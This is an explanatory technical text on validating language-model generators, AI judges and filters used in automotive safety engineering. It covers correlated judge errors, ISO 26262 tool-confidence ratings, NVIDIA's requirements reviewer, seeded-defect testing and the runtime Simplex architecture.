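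Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly the errors of AI judges correlate when each judge chooses the better of two answers to a prompt. A correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means they always err together. If two reviewers each miss a share m of the defects and their errors have correlation ρ, the second reviewer misses a share m + ρ(1 − m) of the defects the first missed. The table applies this formula to the 50 faulty outputs, again with a 10% miss rate for each reviewer.

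| Judges | Correlation of errors | Share of A's misses that B also misses | Faulty outputs that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10% | 0.5 |
| A leading model and a small open one | 0.07 | 16% | 0.8 |
| Small open models | 0.20 | 28% | 1.4 |
| Gemini models | 0.42 | 48% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 60% | 3.0 |

The last row, for models from three competing companies, almost exactly matches the 60% case from the two-reviewer calculation. The pair of a leading and a small model looks far better, but a weak reviewer's errors can be independent simply because it makes many that the other reviewer doesn't. The small models chose the wrong answer about a third of the time, so a 10% miss rate is unrealistic for them. Eleven judges of both kinds, voting together, were right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

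These correlations come from preferences between answers, and they could be different for reviews of vehicle requirements. The figure for the leading models may also be too high. These models disagreed with the reference choice in only about 8% of cases, and if the reference was wrong in some of those cases, models that agreed on the right choice would count as sharing an error.

Other studies also find that judges' errors are not independent. Hossain and colleagues estimate that their main panel of ten judges carries as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are worth about two independent votes and finds almost no benefit from using more than five. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) finds shared errors within and across six model families. It also finds that judges with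 stronger links to other models were more likely to approve outputs they should have rejected, which in a filter means more missed defects.

Using a different type of judge as the second reviewer doesn't necessarily make its errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on scoring tasks. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Unstated scoring conventions or disagreement among the human raters could explain part of this, but the data can't separate the causes. How a change is presented can also sway an automated reviewer.

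Removing a known common cause is likely to help more than adding another model. For AEB-112, the second reviewer could receive only the parent requirement (the car must stop from 50 km/h) and derive the trigger time itself. It may still get the physics wrong, but it can't copy the 0.6 s figure.

### A simple checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities after all. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain has two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main one contains about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults, so it was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it may have no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect".

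Let p be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and q the probability that the simple system has any fault that could make it fail. If the simple system has no such fault, it always shuts the reactor down, leaving hardware breakdowns aside. If it has one, we cautiously assume that it fails whenever the complex system does. The chance that both fail is therefore at most p × q. With p at one in 1,000 and q at one in 100, that is one in 100,000. We can multiply the two probabilities because whether the simple design has a fault doesn't depend on how hard a particular demand is.

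In a filter for AI outputs, the language model corresponds to the complex system and a rule-based check to the simple one. A faulty output gets through only if the model produces it and the check misses it. Whether the bound applies depends on what the check is supposed to catch.

The check that looks up an ASIL in the standard's table is a good candidate for a second reviewer with independent errors. Including the zero classes, there are four severity, five exposure and four controllability ratings, so engineers can test all 80 combinations. If a model writes an ASIL that contradicts its own ratings in 5% of rows, and engineers put the chance of a fault in the check at 1%, at most 0.05% of rows can be expected to pass with such a contradiction. This bound doesn't cover errors in the ratings themselves.

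By contrast, a rule that accepts any trigger time between 0.3 and 3 seconds is certainly imperfect if its job is to stop dangerous trigger times, because it accepts 0.6 s, which is dangerous. So q is 1, and p × q equals p. The rule may still catch some errors, but that doesn't lower p × q. The same holds for a complete filter meant to stop every dangerous requirement, because nobody can list all the ways a requirement can be dangerous.

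Littlewood and Rushby also require failure to be defined by the safety case of the whole system, because detailed requirements are often wrong. A check that compares code with AEB-112 does not meet this condition, but one that recalculates the braking distance from the parent requirement comes closer. Finally, the simple channel must have very little machinery around it. If a language model first has to extract the trigger time from a sentence, a reading error can make even a perfect rule give the wrong result. A record with a separate field for the trigger time avoids this step.

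Even when a rule meets these conditions, engineers don't know p and q exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose a team is equally likely to have understood its system well, with p and q both at 1%, or badly, with p at 10% and q at 30%. The correct combined figure is the average of the two products, about 1.5%. Multiplying the average p (5.5%) by the average q (15.5%) gives only 0.85%. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) returns to this problem for a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". In a filter, the link is especially likely if the same person or language model wrote both the prompt and the rules.

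### A hazard-analysis tool that analyses itself

*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, a paper from Iowa State University, applies its hazard-analysis tool to the tool itself, using a method called Constitutional Meta-STPA. The method treats the language model, the automatic checks, the software that compares several models, the export function and the engineer on call as controllers, and looks for unsafe actions by each. The hazards it found include unlogged model calls and reports that go out with unresolved errors.

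The team derived a "constitution" of 29 rules from such hazards. Eight govern how the tool operates. One of these blocks the PDF and email versions of a report until the automatic checks find no errors or an engineer records a reason for overriding them. The other 21 govern the text of an analysis and require, for example, a measurable condition in every safety constraint.

Language models then analysed a description of the tool, and a program searched their analyses for keywords linked to each rule. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together matched 18 of the 21 text rules and all eight machinery rules. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini matched 12 text rules and three machinery rules. The Claude pair also matched all eight machinery rules for an unrelated code-review assistant, while analyses of hardware such as an emergency braking system matched almost none.

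The team concludes that capable models can recover the rules from the tool's design. The evidence is weak, because the prompts in these runs already contained the rules. When the team varied the prompt for the GPT pair, the version without rules matched six of the eight machinery rules and the full version only three. An earlier run had suggested that stronger rules produce more matches, but the team could not reproduce that result and said so. The number of matches also depends on the length of the tool's description. With the GPT pair, a 66-word description gave four matches and a 490-word description of the same parts gave eight.

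A separate experiment gives better evidence that the 21 text rules are useful. The team wrote 20 requests designed to provoke errors such as invented citations or overconfident verdicts, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The average score was 1.03 without rules, 1.05 with general instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 1.85 with the text rules. But the team wrote both the rules and the scoring scheme, and no practising safety engineers independently checked the scores.

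A tool's analysis of itself can expose a missing log or an unguarded export, because the tool's description mentions those parts, but it can't show that the tool finds all the hazards in a car. A model that misses the hazard of brakes staying on too long may also miss that weakness when it analyses itself. A second model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first model's, and both models in the stronger pair come from Anthropic, so they may share errors.

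The tool can also run several models on the same system and show the engineer where they disagree. At first it matched their findings by identifier and reported 100% disagreement when the models had only named the same controllers differently. It now compares the words in each finding, but comparing by meaning gave match rates 43 to 61 percentage points higher for most types of finding. The measured agreement between reviewers therefore depends heavily on how the software matches their findings.

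### Challenges to safety arguments

Language models can also review the argument that a system is safe. Safety engineers call a reason to doubt such an argument a defeater, for example "the braking tests used only dry roads, so they don't support the claim about wet roads." Models can write dozens of defeaters, but someone has to decide which ones deserve attention.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner tried to automate that decision in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2025). They used 172 challenges that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study, 75 about an adaptive cruise control and 97 about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. Two human reviewers had scored three parts of each challenge from 0 to 2: what the flaw is, where it lies and why it matters.

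The reviewers often disagreed. For the cruise control, they gave different scores for "why" to 33 of the 75 challenges. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.02 for "why", 0.38 for "what" and 0.44 for "where". Kappa can be low when most items get the same score, as they did here, but 33 disagreements is still a lot.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained small classifiers mainly on challenges where the reviewers had agreed, and tested them mainly on challenges where they had disagreed. They report an average F1 score of 0.84 and conclude that the method makes assessment more objective. The score appears to count a prediction as right if it matches either reviewer. In the cruise control test set, the reviewers had given only 1s and 2s for "what" and "why", so wherever they disagreed, a prediction of either 1 or 2 would count as right.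 For "why", the classifier gave the top score to 40 of the 42 challenges. The same method scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when measured against each reviewer separately. It may help identify challenges that are clearly too vague, but it can't settle a disagreement between experts. The scores also measure how specific and reasonable a challenge sounds, which doesn't establish that it is correct.

Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a more basic objection from Graydon, a NASA researcher, whose 2025 analysis found that such work redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions, when the term had meant flaws in the logic of an argument. For example, "the radar may fail" is a hazard that the hazard analysis should already contain. A general search for defeaters may therefore be no substitute for a safety analysis, and a long list of generated challenges can miss the weak step in the argument.

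### Engineers as reviewers

A human reviewer brings knowledge of roads and drivers that a model may lack, but an engineer who sees the model's answer first is no longer independent of it. The risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output over one's own checks or other evidence. An engineer may skip the braking calculation because the filter marked AEB-112 as passed, or lower a rating from C3 to C2 because the model gives a convincing reason, even though the scenario leaves the driver less than a second to react.

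The effect on the two-reviewer calculation can be large. Suppose a model reviews the 50 faulty outputs and misses five. An engineer who reads those five without knowing the model's verdict and misses 10% lets 0.5 through on average. If the model's approval raises the engineer's miss rate to 40%, the average rises to two. The 40% is invented, and the Volvo, Fraunhofer and Abbaspour studies of AI-drafted hazard analyses don't supply a real figure because none reports how many known errors in a draft the engineers caught.

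An experiment could measure this by giving two groups of engineers the same hazard table with known errors. One group would see the model's reasons and the filter's verdicts, and the other would see only the scenarios and ratings. The difference in errors caught would show how much the AI's explanations help or harm. Letting developers decide when to run a check, as AUMOVIO does, doesn't remove the problem, because a clean result invites the same trust.

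Requiring engineers to enter their own severity, exposure and controllability ratings before they see the model's can reduce the bias, because they can't simply adopt its answers. The team can then discuss each row where the ratings differ. Rating an event this way takes almost as long as rating it without AI, so a project might reserve the method for events that could kill someone and for ratings just below an ASIL boundary.

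## Tool confidence under ISO 26262 and how a filter is itself validated

Engineers who skip a check because a filter has already made it are relying on a software tool. Clause 11 of ISO 26262 Part 8 covers confidence in software tools, whether a company buys or writes them, so it applies to a language model that drafts requirements and to the filter that checks its output, just as it applies to a compiler. *LLVM in the Automotive Industry* (Urribarri, 2025) explains that such rules are needed because a tool can introduce an error or fail to detect one, and either can undermine a well-designed system.

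### Tool impact, error detection and the resulting level

A project first describes how it will use the tool. Urribarri, a functional safety engineer at Woven by Toyota, includes in this description the tool's purpose, inputs and outputs, configuration, execution environment, version, known faults and the highest ASIL it will support. For a language model, the configuration would include the exact model version, the prompt and the sampling settings. If engineers use one model to draft both requirements and test cases, those are two use cases and can get different ratings.

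*ISO 26262 Certificates for Tools*, a 2013 set of slides from the testing company TÜV SÜD, explains the next steps. For each use case, engineers look at the inputs and outputs, list what could go wrong, and then give two ratings.

- Tool impact (TI) expresses whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into the product or leave one undetected. TI1 requires an argument that neither can happen. Every other case is TI2.
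- Tool error detection (TD) expresses how confident the project is that it will prevent or detect such a malfunction. TD1 means high confidence and TD2 medium confidence. Every other case is TD3, which TÜV SÜD describes as detection by coincidence.

Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

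A TCL1 tool needs no qualification, while a TCL2 or TCL3 tool does. Siemens' *Clearing the Fog of ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* describes TCL1 as a high level of confidence, whereas Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* calls it the lowest level a project can require. Both descriptions make sense, because a project that is very confident it will catch a tool's errors needs little confidence in the tool itself. A language model can therefore be rated TCL1 even if it is often wrong. Siemens adds that a tool never "achieves" a TCL, because the rating depends on what the tool does in a particular project.

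Take the model that wrote AEB-112, the braking requirement with a trigger time of 0.6 s instead of about a second. It can put an error into the product, so it is TI2. The following TD ratings are invented, for a project with a filter that checks format, references and rough limits, followed by an engineer's review:

| Possible error | What could catch it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger time has no unit | Schema check | TD1 |
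| The requirement uses a signal the car doesn't have | Database lookup | TD1 |
| The trigger time is too short | The engineer's review, or a later simulation | TD2 |
| No requirement covers brakes that stay on too long | A reviewer who happens to think of it | TD3 |

A single undetected dangerous error can hurt someone, so the error with the weakest detection should decide the rating. Here the rating is TD3 and TCL3, even though the filter handles the first two errors almost perfectly. Adding a check can improve it, such as a rule that every malfunction in the HARA needs at least one requirement. TÜV SÜD proposes lowering the TCL this way, and one tool in its example moves from TD3 and TCL3 to TD1 and TCL1.

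The definitions don't specify what percentage of errors counts as "high" confidence, and Siemens calls the TD rating subjective. Semiconductor Engineering describes TD3 as the simple, safe choice and calls for strong evidence for any claim of TD1, such as a redundant tool or a laborious review of the results.

### Four ways to qualify a tool

For TCL2 and TCL3 tools, the standard offers four methods. In the table, "++" means highly recommended and "+" recommended.

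| Method | ASIL A and B | ASIL C, TCL2 | ASIL C, TCL3 | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increased confidence from use | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Evaluation of the tool's development process | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Validation of the tool | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Development in accordance with a safety standard | + | + | ++ | ++ |

TÜV SÜD reproduces these values from the first edition, and a table by TASKING, which sells compilers, gives the same ones. Siemens reports one change in the 2018 edition, which no longer highly recommends developing TCL2 tools to a safety standard. If that is right, the "++" at ASIL D in the last row now applies only to TCL3. All three sources give the same recommendation for validation.

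According to ISO, the four methods are alternatives, so a project chooses a suitable combination, and a single method can be enough. The project should prefer the more strongly recommended methods and has to justify its choice.

All four are difficult to apply to a language model that generates requirements or code:

- Confidence from use requires the same purpose, comparable conditions, an unchanged tool specification and a systematic record of known errors. TÜV SÜD warns that tools often change and that use cases differ. Many language models change several times during a single vehicle project.
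- Evaluating the development process means auditing the vendor, and again for each new version. A carmaker would need the model provider's cooperation.
- Validation has to show that the tool meets its specified requirements, analyse its errors and examine how it reacts to abnormal conditions. This needs a set of tests that matches the use case. For a model that drafts hazard analyses, nobody has a complete definition of a correct output to test against.
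- Development in accordance with a safety standard is only partly possible for any tool, because no safety standard fully applies to tool development. Projects select a relevant subset of the requirements.

Validation suits a filter better, because engineers can specify what it must catch and then test whether it does. Siemens also validates its own tools, arguing that an audited process is only indirect evidence because people don't always follow it. Siemens sells these tools, but its argument is sound and matches the standard's preference at ASIL D.

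### The case for leaving the generator unqualified

Because qualifying a generator is so hard, companies have good reason to try to avoid it. They usually argue that the generator can introduce errors, which makes it TI2, but that a filter detects those errors with high confidence, which gives TD1. The table assigns TCL1 to that combination, so they conclude that the generator needs no qualification.

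The conclusion follows from the table, and hardly anyone would dispute that a language model can introduce errors. The claim about the filter needs evidence that it holds for each type of error the generator can make. A recall of 99% is weak evidence if the 1% of errors the filter misses are all trigger times that are too short.

The filter is also a software tool. It can fail to detect an error, so it is TI2 as well, and every missed defect counts as a tool error. To rate the filter TD1, the project needs a later check, usually an engineer's review or a test, that catches the defects the filter misses. The project therefore needs confidence in the filter instead of the generator, and in turn needs confidence in the later check.

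This works as long as the reviews stay in place. But a filter is attractive largely because it saves review time. Suppose a model produces 50 faulty requirements. Engineers correct everything the filter flags, and when they read requirements the filter accepted, they catch 90% of the faulty ones. The table shows how many faulty requirements remain on average.

| | Filter with 96% recall | Filter with 80% recall |
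|---|---|---|
| Engineers read all accepted requirements | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Engineers read one in ten | 1.8 | 9.1 |

Without a filter, engineers who read everything would leave five. After the cut in reviews, the better filter still improves on that, but the weaker one gives a worse result than no filter. An error in the estimated recall mattered little before the cut, but after it the result depends almost entirely on that estimate. The calculation assumes that engineers and the filter make independent errors, and common-cause errors would make every number in the table larger.

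A project can easily end up with a circular argument. The generator is classified as TCL1 because the filter catches its errors, the filter is classified as TCL1 because engineers review its results, and the engineers review less because the filter exists. To avoid this, the tool classification should name the reviews it relies on, and anyone who wants to shorten one of them should have to classify the tools again.

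An article in Semiconductor Engineering criticises a similar shortcut by some vendors of chip-design software, who claim TD1 for a complete chain of their own tools. It points out that design code may compile cleanly in one vendor's tools but reveal problems in another's. The article promotes a competitor's qualification kits, but the same weakness exists if one company supplies both the generator and the model that checks it.

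The alternative is to accept a higher TCL. Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 Compliance, Should All EDA Tools Be TCL1* points out that TCL2 and TCL3 tools are acceptable once a project has qualified them. A company that wants to shorten its reviews could rate the filter TCL3 and validate it.

### NVIDIA's requirements reviewer

*Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026), a slide deck dated 10 June, sets out NVIDIA's position on a tool of this kind. The tool reviews the software requirements for DriveOS, the operating system of NVIDIA's driving computers. According to the slides, thousands of documents and other work products create tens of millions of pairs to compare, and manual review would take tens of thousands of working days. The order of magnitude for the pairs is plausible, since 7,000 requirements form about 24.5 million.

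NVIDIA wants to introduce AI reviewers before AI generators. The reviewer reports problems in human-written requirements but can't edit them, and an engineer decides what to do. Di Miscio and Saracino argue that this limits the risk to overconfidence, whereas a generator could put errors directly into a work product. Once the reviewer works reliably, NVIDIA intends to use it to catch errors in AI-generated requirements, with people supervising both the reviewer and the generator.

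The tool checks how well requirements break down into smaller ones, and whether they are correct, complete and consistent. The team divided the tool's operation into eight phases and analysed the possible errors in each. Deterministic phases always give the same result for the same input.

| Phase | Type | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start and configure the service | Deterministic | – |
| 2. Receive and validate the request | Deterministic | – |
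| 3. Fetch the input from the knowledge base | Deterministic | R1: malformed input |
| 4. Prepare the documents for the search by similarity | Hybrid | – |
| 5. Combine the input data | Hybrid | – |
| 6. Analyse the requirements with several AI agents | Mostly language model | R3: false alarms; R4: missed defects |
| 7. Store the results | Deterministic | – |
| 8. Transfer the results to the analysis database | Deterministic | R2: malformed output |

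For R1 and R2, the defences are precautions by the user and checks where data enters or leaves the tool. For R3 and R4, they are measures in the tool, rules for its use, and later development activities that may still find the error. According to Di Miscio and Saracino, false alarms may also affect safety, because an engineer may misinterpret a finding and, in the worst case, change a requirement that was already correct.

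Dividing the tool into phases is useful because ordinary tests can cover most of the deterministic phases. But the analysis seems too optimistic in two places. Under R2, the slides mention that flipped flags can produce missed defects, yet they describe the impact as an aborted review and wasted resources. An engineer will notice a corrupted file, but a single "fail" that has turned into a "pass" looks like any other pass. The slides also list no residual risk for phases 4 and 5. If the search fails to retrieve a conflicting requirement, the AI agents in phase 6 can't find the conflict. This would appear as a missed defect under R4, although its cause is in an earlier phase.

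NVIDIA tunes the reviewer for high recall and accepts more false alarms. According to the slides, an additional review takes little effort if it repeats an earlier one, and it is useful if nobody has looked at the requirement yet. This holds only if the false alarms don't lead engineers to dismiss real ones. Voting among several models, one of the proposed remedies, can also lower recall, because a majority vote drops defects that only one model detected.

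NVIDIA expects the tool to be classified as TI2, because it can introduce or mask errors in safety-related requirements, and as TD1, because of the combination of design measures, checks on inputs and outputs, rules for its use and later development activities. Together, these ratings give TCL1. NVIDIA's condition is that the tool "must not be used as sole evidence" that the requirements are adequate. Its findings may support the case, but the argument must rest on human review assisted by the tool.

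This condition keeps the TCL1 argument from becoming circular, but it is hard to reconcile with the reason for building the tool. If engineers can't compare tens of millions of pairs of requirements, the AI's check is the only review most pairs get. When it misses a contradiction between two requirements, only a later test can reveal it, and only if someone wrote a test in which the two conflict. The TD1 rating is much easier to defend for defects within a single requirement, which an engineer reads anyway.

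The classification is the company's own expectation. The slides contain no measured recall and no report that an independent assessor has accepted the classification. They are good evidence of how a major supplier intends to argue its case, and a sensible template for the phase-by-phase analysis.

### Testing a filter with seeded defects

To support TD1 with more than an argument, a team can measure how often the filter misses a defect. It plants known errors in test material, runs the filter and counts the misses. For requirements, the test could work as follows:

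1. Engineers collect requirements that they have reviewed carefully and consider correct.
2. They plant one defect in each of several hundred, for example by shortening a trigger time, swapping two signals or deleting a condition.
3. They mix in untouched requirements. Without these, a filter that rejects everything would get a perfect score.
4. They freeze the filter's version, run it once on the whole set and count missed defects and false alarms.
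5. They check the reason for every alarm. If the filter flags AEB-112 for its wording and overlooks the 0.6 s, the engineer may fix the wording and approve the number, so this should count as a miss.

How many defects the test needs follows from a short calculation. Let m be the filter's miss rate, the share of defects it fails to flag. If the defects are independent, the filter catches one with probability 1 − m, and all n of them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Suppose the team wants to show that m is below 1%. It chooses n so large that a filter with a miss rate of exactly 1% would get through without a miss at most 5% of the time:

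0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, so the team needs 299 defects. A filter with a higher miss rate is even less likely to catch them all. For a miss rate of 0.1%, the same formula gives 2,995 defects. As a rule of thumb, if the filter catches all n defects, the result supports a miss rate below about 3/n.

| Claimed upper limit for the miss rate | Defects needed, with no misses |
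|---|---|
| 4% | 74 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Here, 95% confidence means that a filter too weak for the claim would pass the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the filter catches 95% of defects, or that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. The guarantee weakens if the team keeps testing new filters until one passes. If ten different filters each miss 1% of defects, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes, even if each is tested on a fresh set of defects.

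A good filter can also fail this test. One that misses 0.5% of defects, half the permitted rate, catches all 299 only 22% of the time. A team that wants to allow one miss has to plan for 473 defects from the start. If it starts with 299, sees a miss and adds defects until the filter passes, the confidence is lower than 95%.

### Choosing defects that resemble real ones

The formula assumes that the defects are independent and that they represent the errors the filter will face. Neither is easy to achieve.

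Independence fails when many defects are variations of a few. If a script creates 299 defects from 30 patterns and the filter treats every variation of a pattern alike, the test contains only about 30 independent tests. Thirty catches without a miss support a miss rate below 9.5%, whereas 299 independent catches would support one below 1%. Running the same defect through a language-model filter ten times measures how consistent the filter is on that defect, but adds no new defects to the test.

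The mix of defects matters just as much. Suppose a filter catches every invented signal but misses 20% of wrong values. If wrong values make up 5% of the defects in the test set, the overall miss rate is 1%. If they make up half of the defects in a real project, the same filter has a miss rate of 10%.

The best way to get the right mix of errors is to review a sample of the generator's outputs thoroughly, record each error and build the test set in the same proportions. Engineers will still underestimate how common hard-to-spot errors are, because they can't record the ones they miss. Defects that surfaced late in earlier projects, in simulation or on the road, can fill part of this gap.

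An average over all defect types can also hide a weakness in the most dangerous one. If only ten of the 299 defects are controllability ratings that are too low, and the filter catches all ten, the team can only claim a miss rate below 26% for that type. To claim 1%, it needs 299 ratings that are too low. It would make sense to set the strictest target for errors that could kill someone and a looser one for formatting errors, which later steps catch.

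The people who plant the defects should not also write the filter's rules or prompt, because the test will then contain the errors the filter's designers already had in mind. Using a language model to invent defects carries a similar risk, since it will tend to produce ones that it, and perhaps a related model in the filter, can recognise.

Di Miscio and Saracino propose a "golden" data set of cases with known correct results, and warn that traditional scoring metrics misjudge details that matter for safety. They name ROUGE, which counts shared words, and BERT, a language model used to compare meaning. Like the similarity score in *ArgRE*, both might hardly distinguish a finding of 0.6 s from one of 1.0 s. A seeded defect avoids much of this problem because the team knows exactly which error the filter should report.

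Even a filter with a low miss rate can let many faulty outputs through if it receives enough of them. At a miss rate of 1%, a project whose model produces 50 faulty requirements can expect an average of 0.5 misses, while a carmaker that processes 10,000 faulty requirements across all its projects can expect 100. Later reviews and tests have to catch these.

### When the test has to be repeated

TÜV SÜD limits its certificates to specific tool versions and requires a separate classification for every use that the manual doesn't list. Siemens considers it illogical to certify all future versions of a tool in advance. In its view, a new version requires at least a review of the classification and may require a new certificate.

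For a filter with a language model inside, a new version can be as small as one sentence in the prompt. Changes outside the filter matter too:

| Change | What may happen | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or threshold in the filter | It makes different decisions on the same requirement | The full test, including correct requirements |
| New model or prompt in the generator | The generator makes different errors | A review of its outputs, then a test with the new mix |
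| New vehicle or function | Rules and signal lists no longer fit | A test with defects from that project |
| Correction of a single rule | The rule may reject or accept too much | The tests for the affected types of error |

Teams are likely to overlook a change in the generator because the filter stays the same. In the wiper experiment by Pavel and colleagues, for example, a better prompt removed the invented signals that a catalogue lookup would have caught, but the generator still confused real signals with one another. A better generator can therefore lower a filter's recall even though it makes fewer errors overall.

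Hosted models are also a problem because the provider may change them without notice, as apparently happened with Microsoft's content filter in Donoher's case. A company can run a fixed version on its own computers or ask the provider for one. It can also run a small daily check, for example on 50 seeded defects that the validated version catches every time. If a silent change makes the filter miss 10% of such defects, the check has a 99.5% chance of detecting the change. A change that makes it miss 1% would go undetected on most days, so the daily check can't replace the full test.

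After a failed test, the team can use the missed defects to improve the filter, but those defects then no longer count as evidence, because the filter may have learned those cases and little else. The next test needs new defects. It helps to keep a reserve of defects that nobody working on the filter has seen, though producing it will probably cost more than running the tests.

### Rating risk by how engineers use a model

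Fully testing every use of a language model would be excessive. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026), from the FZI Research Center in Karlsruhe, proposes rating each use by the model's autonomy and the impact of a wrong output, as a quicker way to decide where to focus the effort.

Autonomy has four levels. At level 0, the model only improves what a person gives it. At level 1, it makes its own suggestions and a person approves each one. At level 2, it carries out a task while a person monitors it, and at level 3, nobody checks the output before its use. Impact is low if mistakes are minor or reversible, medium if they can spread into later steps, and high if the model directly influences the system's design or behaviour. A matrix combines the two into four levels of risk:

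| Risk | Typical use | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Searching documents, helping with documentation | Ordinary quality management and a plausibility check |
| Low | Checking requirements for consistency | Continuous monitoring and explanations of the output |
| Medium | Generating requirements or test cases | Explicit validation before use, and a person who confirms the results |
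| High | Changing control logic or verification results with little supervision | Comprehensive validation, a fallback and a structured safety argument |

One of the paper's examples is a requirements checker that flags problems and suggests new wording. It is level 1 because the user has to approve every change, and its impact is medium, so the resulting risk is low. Otten and colleagues reason that the user remains in charge and that potential deviations are "detected immediately". This is true of bad suggestions, but when the checker misses a defect, it gives the user nothing to review. NVIDIA treats this case, its R4, as a separate risk with a potential safety impact.

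The framework also makes the loss of human review harder to overlook than clause 11 does. Suppose a filter flags problems and an engineer still reads every requirement. The framework would probably rate the filter low risk, and clause 11 could rate it TCL1. If the company then stops reviewing the requirements the filter accepts, the filter operates at level 3 and directly determines what enters a safety-related work product, so the framework rates it high risk. Under clause 11, the filter remains TI2, and its TCL changes only if someone revises the TD rating.

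The matrix is less useful for deciding how much evidence a filter needs, because it gives no numbers and doesn't take account of the ASIL or of how well later tests detect errors. Otten and colleagues say that further research has to validate the framework and that it can't yet measure how mature an application is. A project could use the matrix to sort its planned uses of AI, then apply clause 11 to everything that affects an ASIL-rated system.

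### What current and planned standards say about AI tools

The 2018 version of Clause 11 predates today's language models, and a new edition is being prepared. According to ISO, the second working draft of Part 8 was open for comments until 3 March 2026. The next stage is a 12-week ballot on the full draft, which ISO lists as starting on 14 October 2026, so it should end in early January 2027. BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, the British standards body's list of current projects, shows the same October date for public comments.

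The draft's scope still includes confidence in the use of software tools, in the same words as the 2018 edition, and doesn't mention AI. The detailed requirements of clause 11 could still change, so the scope doesn't settle how the new edition will treat language models. UL Solutions' *What to Expect With Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), an early forecast, puts publication no earlier than 2027 and describes changes to Part 6, on software, for machine learning. Those changes would mainly concern trained models in the vehicle's software. Until the new edition appears, projects have to apply the 2018 clause to AI tools and justify their ratings themselves.

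ISO states in the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, its 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, that the document gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI methods. A chatbot that writes C code for the brakes would be one such tool. The document's clause on tools covers AI development frameworks and software for developing AI models. It would apply to the software a company uses to train a pedestrian detector for its cars. BSI's list also contains proposals for a two-part standard, ISO 8800, with one part for definitions and concepts and the other for general requirements.

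A more general document does cover AI as a development tool. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) is the final draft of the technical report TR 5469, which applies to all industries. Its scope includes the use of AI to design and develop safety-related functions. As an example of a classification, it sorts uses of AI into levels:

- A1 and A2 cover AI inside a safety-related system, with and without automated decisions.
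- B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only during development. At B1, the function they develop with it can make automated decisions, and at B2 it can't.
- C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- D covers AI that can't affect the safety function because the two are sufficiently separated.

A model that drafts requirements for automatic emergency braking would be B1, since the finished function brakes without asking the driver. ISO/PAS 8800 covers only uses that correspond to A1, A2 and C, which confirms that AI development tools are outside its scope. The B levels are useful labels, but they don't replace a tool classification. They depend on what the finished function does, regardless of whether anyone checks the AI's output, so adding even an excellent filter would leave the model at B1.

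A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is extending this work in a series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The comment period for Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, its scope covers AI that engineers use to "design, develop and verify" safety-related functions. The 2023 draft of TR 5469 mentioned only design and development. With verification included, the scope covers AI reviewers such as NVIDIA's as well as models that write requirements.

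## Filtering model outputs while the vehicle is driving

If the finished car contains a trained model that steers or brakes, a runtime filter can check the model's commands on the road. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) a car covers three metres in a tenth of a second, so the filter has to accept or reject each command within milliseconds, without an engineer's review. If it rejects a steering command, the car keeps moving and needs another command at once, whereas an engineering filter can reject AEB-112 and leave the project as it was.

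An engineering filter can reject outputs by default, because a false alarm only adds review time. A runtime filter that brakes hard when the motorway ahead is clear may cause a rear-end collision, so neither accepting nor rejecting is safe in every case.

### A simple controller beside a complex one

The oldest widely used design for this problem is the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Its original purpose was to let engineers change control software safely while the system is running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, "Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture"). Lui Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, explains that a system combining two algorithms this way keeps the safety of one while gaining the features of the other.

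Slides based on Sha's, University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, show three parts:

- A complex controller performs better but is less reliable. In a car, this could be a neural network that plans the route through traffic.
- A simple fallback controller performs worse but is highly reliable. It might only brake in a straight line.
- A safety check with a switch decides which of the two controls the system.

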